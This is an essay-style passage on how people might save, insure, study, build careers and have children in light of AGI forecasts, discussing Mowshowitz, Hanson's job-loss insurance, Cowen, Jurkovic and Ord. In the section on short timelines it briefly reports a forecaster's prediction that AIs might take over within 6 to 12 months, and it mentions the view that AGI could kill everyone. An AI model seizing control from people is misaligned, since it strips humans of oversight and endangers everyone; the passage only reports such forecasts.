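Whether he is right depends on where the saver would otherwise put the money. Suppose the investments earn 7% a year and the saver's income tax rate is 22% throughout. Even after the penalty, the retirement account beats an ordinary account whose interest is taxed every year after about ten years. It takes nearly 30 years to beat shares whose gains are taxed once, at 15%, when they are sold, which is too long for someone who expects AGI by 2035. But people who withdraw early have often just lost their jobs, and so owe tax at a lower rate. A drop from 22% to 12% cancels the penalty. An employer's matching contributions can also outweigh it.

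Mowshowitz also advised people who fear AI not to borrow heavily in the hope of never having to repay, except through a mortgage. A loan due in 2033 makes borrowers richer only if they never repay it. Those who intend to repay if the world still exists must start saving now, which defeats the purpose of borrowing. He thought this held even under Yudkowsky's view that AGI is almost certain by 2050 and would almost certainly kill everyone, because the loan could easily come due before then. A mortgage is a better bet because it lasts for decades, often at a low fixed rate, though it ties the owner to one place.

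Mowshowitz also recalled the nuclear strategists at the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, who didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they did not expect to live long enough to use them. He thought this was perhaps not so crazy, given how close the Cold War came to disaster. But the nuclear war never came, and the strategists still had to pay for their old age.

### Hanson's insurance against losing all the jobs

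Saving is an expensive way to prepare for mass unemployment, because people must set the money aside whether or not the jobs disappear. Insurance would cost less, since it pays out only if they do. Hanson has long promoted a way to provide this insurance. He calls the proposal the most obviously helpful policy response to advanced AI, and complains that he has never persuaded anyone who worries about AI to set it up.

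Hanson suggests first defining "robots take most jobs" as a fall in the share of people working or looking for work from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, before a set date. An organizer then buys assets that should hold their value whether or not this happens, such as index funds of the world's shares, bonds and real estate, and splits each asset into two claims. One claim becomes the whole asset if robots take most jobs by the date, and the other becomes the whole asset if they don't. The organizer takes no risk, because exactly one of the claims will pay out.

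Workers buy the claim that pays out if the jobs disappear by a set date, and investors buy the claim that pays out if the jobs survive. Suppose a share in the fund costs $100 and the workers' claim sells for $5. An investor pays $95 for the other claim and gets the full share if the jobs survive, so the extra $5 is the reward for insuring the worker. If the jobs disappear, the worker gets the share and can sell it to live on. Workers who lose their jobs early could sell their claims before the date, at a price that would rise as the wider job loss came to look more likely. As the date approaches, workers switch to claims with a later date.

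Hanson adds that the prices would give the public a forecast of when robots will take most jobs. In the example, a price of $5 out of $100 implies a 5% chance only if the fund would be worth about the same whether or not robots took over. If investors expected the fund to triple in value when robots took over, the same price would imply a chance of less than 2%.

He puts the cost of insuring a typical US worker at about $300 a year, which is a 1% yearly risk multiplied by a $30,000 wage. The arithmetic is correct, but $30,000 replaces the wage for only one year. Replacing 20 years of wages would take $600,000 of cover, which, ignoring interest, costs $6,000 a year, or a fifth of the wage. Replacing five years of wages would cost $1,500 a year. Many people could afford that, and it would give them time to see what governments did.

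The trigger also leaves gaps. A translator whose profession disappears while most other people still have jobs gets nothing, and nobody gets anything if the decline takes 15 years. Cowen's put options pay in a market crash, but robots could take most jobs during a boom, when the options would pay nothing.

Mowshowitz objected that if mass unemployment changes society for the worse, insured people will suffer too. Hanson replied that the more people have insurance, the less society will suffer. This is a good argument for Hanson's suggestion that a city or a large employer buy insurance for everybody. But it gives an individual little reason to buy first, because they would be relying on courts to enforce their claim in a country where almost no one else had an income.

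Hanson thinks that regulations may forbid selling these claims to workers, so for now people must make do with what they can buy. According to *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), investors already use shares in AI companies as partial insurance against AI taking their income, since they can't buy the privately held stakes that would gain most. In its model, a 1% chance of a sudden AI takeover of this kind is enough to roughly double the price of AI shares relative to their dividends, compared with other shares. Anyone who buys them for protection now therefore pays a high price. Mowshowitz objected in 2023 that buying shares in an AI company that needs cash helps it build dangerous systems faster. He made an exception for giants such as Google and Microsoft, whose spending hardly depends on their share price. Most people with an ordinary index fund already own shares in both.

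## Should people still study, build careers and have children?

In his advice on work, Cowen urges people to change their habits at once, and he thinks the usual path into a well-paid profession has become risky. Some people who expect AGI within a few years call for change just as urgently, but much of their advice is for those who want to influence how AI turns out, and it would suit few others.

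### Cowen's case for working harder

In March 2026 Cowen argued, in Marginal Revolution's *Why you should work much harder RIGHT NOW*, that people should work harder now whether AI lowers or raises the value of their human capital, the skills and knowledge that let a person earn a wage. If AI will make those skills less valuable, today's wages are high compared with future ones, so people should earn while they can. If AI could make them more valuable, people should learn to use it now, and the extra income would help them buy assets that gain from AI. One reader gave the example of the best carriage maker in Belgium around the time the car appeared, who could work more either by taking as many orders as possible before the trade died or by getting a car and learning to fix it.

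Cowen limits the falling-wage case for working more now to jobs where pay rises with effort. The argument also requires money to be worth having later. Suppose a translator earns $40 an hour now and expects to earn $20 in five years. An hour of work now earns as much as two hours then, so working more now makes sense unless AI is about to make everyone rich or kill everyone.

If the translator expects pay to rise to $80 an hour in five years, wages alone are a reason to rest now and work later. Cowen can still recommend effort now because learning may raise the later wage further. Two hundred hours of study would cost the translator $8,000 in lost pay. If it adds 5% to the later wage, or $4 an hour, it pays for itself in 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, provided the skill stays useful that long. In an EconTalk interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026), Cowen predicted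 that "good prompting will occur automatically" before long, so learning clever ways to phrase requests is probably a poor investment.

The argument works least well for students. A degree is an investment in human capital, so if AI will make human capital less valuable, a student has a reason to leave and earn money while wages are high. Cowen doesn't draw that conclusion in his post, but it follows from his reasoning. "Work harder" also leaves out the carriage maker's real problem, which is that he can't spend the same hours on both orders and engines.

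### College and the people who follow the rules

Cowen has avoided a plain yes or no on college. Russ Roberts, who hosts EconTalk and runs a college in Israel, raised the question of whether people should still go, then asked what to tell an 18-year-old. Cowen advised learning AI and looking for what the economist Luis Garicano calls "messy jobs", in which people do varied work that nobody can turn into a routine and solve problems that other people cause.

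He was more definite about how colleges should change. He would spend a third of course time on using AI, mostly inside ordinary subjects, so that a class on Homer's *Odyssey* would teach students both the poem and how to question an AI about it. He said the main obstacle is that the professors don't know how to do this. He also expects AI to replace grades eventually, because an employer would learn more from a day of AI testing than from a transcript. That would remove one of the main things students pay for. Employers still ask for degrees, though, and someone who starts college in 2027 will mostly be applying to employers who are used to them.

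At Google DeepMind in July, Cowen described a video call with a 15-year-old from Long Island who was building AI agents, had a company and wanted help getting a grant. Asked about college, the boy said his grades were terrible and he hadn't thought about it. Cowen thought the boy had a reasonably high chance of doing great compared with his peers. Cowen calls such people "AI maniacs", as a compliment, and expects them to do well in almost every field.

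He is much gloomier about the people he calls rule-followers, who go from good families to good universities and then into law, finance or consulting. He suggested that two-thirds of them might be "toast" within 20 to 25 years, which works out at about 4 or 5% a year. By "toast" he meant working as a mid-level manager at an energy company in Houston for $300,000 a year, when they had expected $1.5 million. He worries mostly about the political effects, because these people have a lot of influence and will be angry.

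The boy from Long Island is weak evidence for skipping college because, unlike most 15-year-olds with terrible grades, he had already started a company and got Cowen on a call. Krishnamurthi, a computer scientist at Brown University, makes a good case for attending in *Advice to the New College Student in the AI Era* (2026). He noticed that the people having the most fun with AI were often over 40. They already knew their fields, so they had good questions to ask and could tell when an answer was wrong. He therefore tells students that the purpose of college is to come out "as close to middle-aged as possible", at least mentally. Cowen partly agrees, since he thinks a 53-year-old who knows an institution well can lead its use of AI as easily as a 23-year-old.

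Depth takes years to acquire, and AI may become the better judge in the meantime, a worry that is most serious for academics. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026), Jascha Sohl-Dickstein of Anthropic told young researchers in June that going from a PhD to a permanent professorship is not a safe plan if AGI comes within three years, because AI might soon do two years of their work better from a single prompt. He recommended research that benefits as computing power grows, but told them not to let AI write their first drafts, because writing is how people think. Cowen, who expects a much slower transition, thinks colleges should still teach students to write on their own for the same reason.

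In *Seven Ways to Avoid Losing Your Job to AI*, Cowen (2026) recommends medicine, running experiments, gathering data and hands-on energy jobs to people already in work. He argues that AI will propose many new drugs, but people will still have to test them on patients, deal with regulators and take legal responsibility. He would not be surprised if healthcare grew from just under 20% of the US economy to over 30% in several decades. Since GPT-4 came out in 2023, he has also changed his own work, writing fewer books and making about two and a half times as many appearances in person, where AI can't compete with him.

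Others who expect slow change also expect people to adapt. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that no single lab achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work, but that future jobs will be radically different.

### Young workers and the choice of a course

Studies from 2026 disagree about how much AI has already hurt young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, August 2026). The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that there was no discernible fall in total headcount (*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, October 2026). Statistics Canada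 found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring (reported by Head Topics in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

The French result is what we would expect if firms were hiring fewer beginners and keeping everyone else, but the Canadian result is a reason to suspect a weak job market as well. Comparing jobs that are more and less exposed to AI is also difficult because many of the jobs AI can do can be done from home. Cowen cites a study that tried to separate the two effects and found that working from home explained more of the slowdown in hiring young people than AI did. Young lawyers who work from home are harder to train and easier to overlook, which could reduce hiring even if AI had no effect. The 19% gap is therefore a reason to worry about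 entry-level jobs, but it probably overstates the effect of AI alone.

It is even less useful for deciding what to study. Someone who starts a degree in 2027 will graduate around 2031, when different jobs may be exposed. Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warns against looking only at which jobs AI will hurt. In the charity's *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* (2026), he says it makes little sense to tell a student who could be a consultant to become a plumber, because consultants earn so much more to begin with. If a consultant earns $90,000 and a plumber $60,000, and their pay changes by -3% and +2% a year, the plumber catches up after eight years. If the consultant's pay falls by 10% a year instead, the plumber catches up in just over three years, less time than a degree takes. Todd would suggest the student look for messier or more social office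 work, and would recommend a trade mainly to people who were already undecided.

Todd also doubts that automating part of a job usually destroys it. Radiologists spend about a third of their time analyzing images, which AI does well, but their numbers have grown and they earn around $500,000 a year in the United States. Cash machines halved the number of staff a bank branch needed, but that made branches cheaper to open, so banks opened more and the number of tellers rose for 20 years. It fell once people began banking on their phones. Both examples support choosing a field that AI will only partly automate, though for tellers the benefit was temporary. Todd talks about "riding the wave" of whatever is valuable at the time, and doesn't expect anyone to find a permanently safe job.

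Whether a degree is worth it depends heavily on its cost. Suppose it costs $150,000 in fees and lost wages over four years, then raises pay by $20,000 a year for 40 years if careers remain normal, and by nothing if they don't. With interest at 3%, the degree breaks even if the chance of a normal career is about one in three. If it costs $300,000, that chance has to be about two in three. The calculation is crude, since the extra pay could vanish after ten years, and a degree has benefits other than pay. But it suggests that someone who takes AI seriously should still accept a place on a cheap, useful course, and should think much harder about an expensive one that was barely worth it before.

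### Advice for people who expect AGI soon

The best-known guide to planning for very short timelines is Nikola Jurkovic's *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (2024). Jurkovic, who works on AI safety, expected AGI by the end of 2027, and defined it as AI able to do 95% of the remote work of 2022. He advised readers to "speedrun everything". He suggested that people who planned to spend a year at an unimportant company to build a résumé consider applying to an AGI company right away. He thought only what had to happen before AGI was worth doing, because AGI could do the rest. He also told readers to look after their health, since they would need to be in good shape when events sped up.

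In a February 2026 edit to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, he moved his date later, to the end of 2029, and called his predictions for 2025 "a bit too bullish". By 17 November he had returned to the end of 2027, mainly because of a report by METR, an organization that measures what AI can do, on how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected several other forecasters' reactions to the report, including a prediction by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months.

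Jurkovic's original forecast may well be right, but a student who started college in autumn 2024 has already seen him move it by two years and then back. A student who acted on these forecasts by dropping out in 2024 and re-enrolling in early 2026 would now be wondering whether to drop out again.

In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) plans for an even shorter horizon. He tells people in AI safety to choose work likely to produce results within 6 to 12 months, such as persuading AI companies to slow down or lobbying California's government to make them. In a separate post, he suggests treating 2027 and 2028 in Washington or the San Francisco Bay Area as a long work trip, except for people who expect to die soon and would rather spend their last months with loved ones.

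All this advice is about influencing AGI, and influence is worthless if it comes too late. Someone who takes a five-year course to make AGI safer will have wasted it if AGI arrives before they finish. The loss is smaller for someone who took the course to get a job, because AGI would probably have upended whatever job they took instead of studying. If AGI comes late, that person may need the qualification for 40 years.

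Even people who want to influence AI disagree about how much to hurry. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives an 80% range of 3 to 100 years for AI that transforms the world, with about a one in five chance that it arrives within five years. A book that takes five years to have an effect therefore keeps about 80% of its expected value. If someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, Ord guesses that it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI. His examples include PhDs, major career changes and new organizations. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi similarly complains that people trying to prevent extinction put too much into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years.

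A critic on the EA Forum replied that most people in the field should concentrate on the early scenarios anyway, because few people are working on them, they are more dangerous, and it is easier to plan for a world that still looks like this one. The critic added that work aimed at an early AGI usually helps if AGI comes late, while work aimed at a late AGI less often helps if it comes early. The critic also had shorter timelines than Ord, and gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years.

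A five-year project keeps 80% of its value on Ord's figures and about 50% on the critic's. If the project would do three times as much good as the best quick alternative, both should choose it. If it would do one and a half times as much, Ord should still choose it but the critic should not, even before counting the extra value of early work. So someone with one outstanding long-term opportunity can mostly ignore the dispute, which matters when the options are similar.

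Todd's advice falls between the two. He sketches three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and says not everyone needs to bet on the earliest. A senior government official can do a lot now, so should perhaps act as if time is short, while a new graduate has little influence yet and more reason to build skills. People who want to move into work on AI risk can often do so in a few months, he says, because organizations in the field badly need managers, communicators and people who know government.

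In *What I might do if I were a high-schooler in 2027*, Jurkovic (2026) says he would probably go on strike from school and demand a pause in AI development. He asks what students' education is for if AI might kill them before they get a job, or might do every job. But he would talk to his parents first and keep an eye on his educational standing, "because timelines might be long after all". That caution is a good answer to his own question. A strike does more for the cause than for the student, who would be badly placed without qualifications in any future where employers still want them.

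### Having and raising children

A child born in 2027 turns 18 in 2045. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, when the child would be 11. Cowen expects the rule-followers to decline over 20 to 25 years, a period that would end at about the time the child finished university. Even if the slower forecast is right, the child may not grow up into a world like today's. The expectation of slow change is therefore a poor reason to have children, though fast change would not necessarily give them bad lives.

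Hanson's best-known argument in this area is that a shrinking population will halt innovation. That is about what a society needs, and gives a couple no particular reason to think their own child will be fine. Cowen's best-known argument, which he made at DeepMind, is that the "fertility crisis" is one more reason universities will lose students and status. Neither economist's argument advises people to have children on the grounds that AI will advance slowly.

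Cowen does have advice for people who are already parents. Managerial Econ's *How to raise kids in the age of AI* (2025) reprints part of an essay he co-wrote for The Free Press. The essay warns that children who expect hard work to take them to the top of a field will be disappointed, and that the skill of getting good grades is very close to what AI does best. It advises parents to encourage initiative, friendships and hobbies, to choose carefully which AI products their children use, and to teach them that worthwhile work need not be paid and that they should not expect stability. Most of this would be good advice without AI. The exception is the warning about stability, which someone who expected the next 20 years to be ordinary would not give.

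Mowshowitz's general advice in 2023 was to go on living a mostly normal life, because people who give that up in expectation of AGI have to live with the result if it doesn't come. When asked whether to have children, he said yes, even though he thought AGI might well destroy everything. He argued that children make the world and their parents' lives better even if the world then ends, and said he would rather exist for a short time than never exist.

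The argument that a short life is better than none can't show that anyone ought to have children, because a child who is never born doesn't miss anything. But it is a reply to people who think it would be wrong to have a child who may die young, provided the child's life is good while it lasts. A simpler and stronger reason to have a child is that the parents want one and would be sorry to have missed the chance.

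Waiting to see what happens is also riskier with children than with savings. A saver can take the trip to Italy in 2030, but a woman of 38 who waits until 2030 may no longer be able to have a child. At 25, waiting a few years is much less risky, and after the delay it may be clearer whether Jurkovic or Cowen was right. The case for waiting is strongest for young people who plan to spend the next two years working on AI risk, since a baby would take up much of the time they think matters most.

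### "You will be OK"

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, tried to reassure young people in a LessWrong post called *You will be OK*, explaining why he thought most of them would be. The obvious objection is that settled people bear less of the risk than the young. A professor with savings and a reputation would be hurt less by misjudging the job market than a student would.

Cowen conceded to an audience at DeepMind that at 64 he could "run out the clock" and be fine, but that if he were 18 he would feel he had to work hard to avoid falling behind. He said the same of Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who was listening. Both men already have an audience, but Cowen expected that far fewer people would be able to build one like theirs. Extinction would also take about 40 more years of life from a 20-year-old than from Cowen.

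Barak may still be right, but the objection shows that his own calm is poor evidence for his readers. Some of them have found their own ways of living with the uncertainty. Jiao (2026), in *Elegy for What's Left of the Normal*, describes finishing university while mourning a normal life that hasn't ended yet, and noticing that life more because of the mourning. Young people also have more time to start again. The worst-placed person may be a 45-year-old consultant with a large mortgage, who is too young to hold on until retirement and has spent 20 years following the rules.
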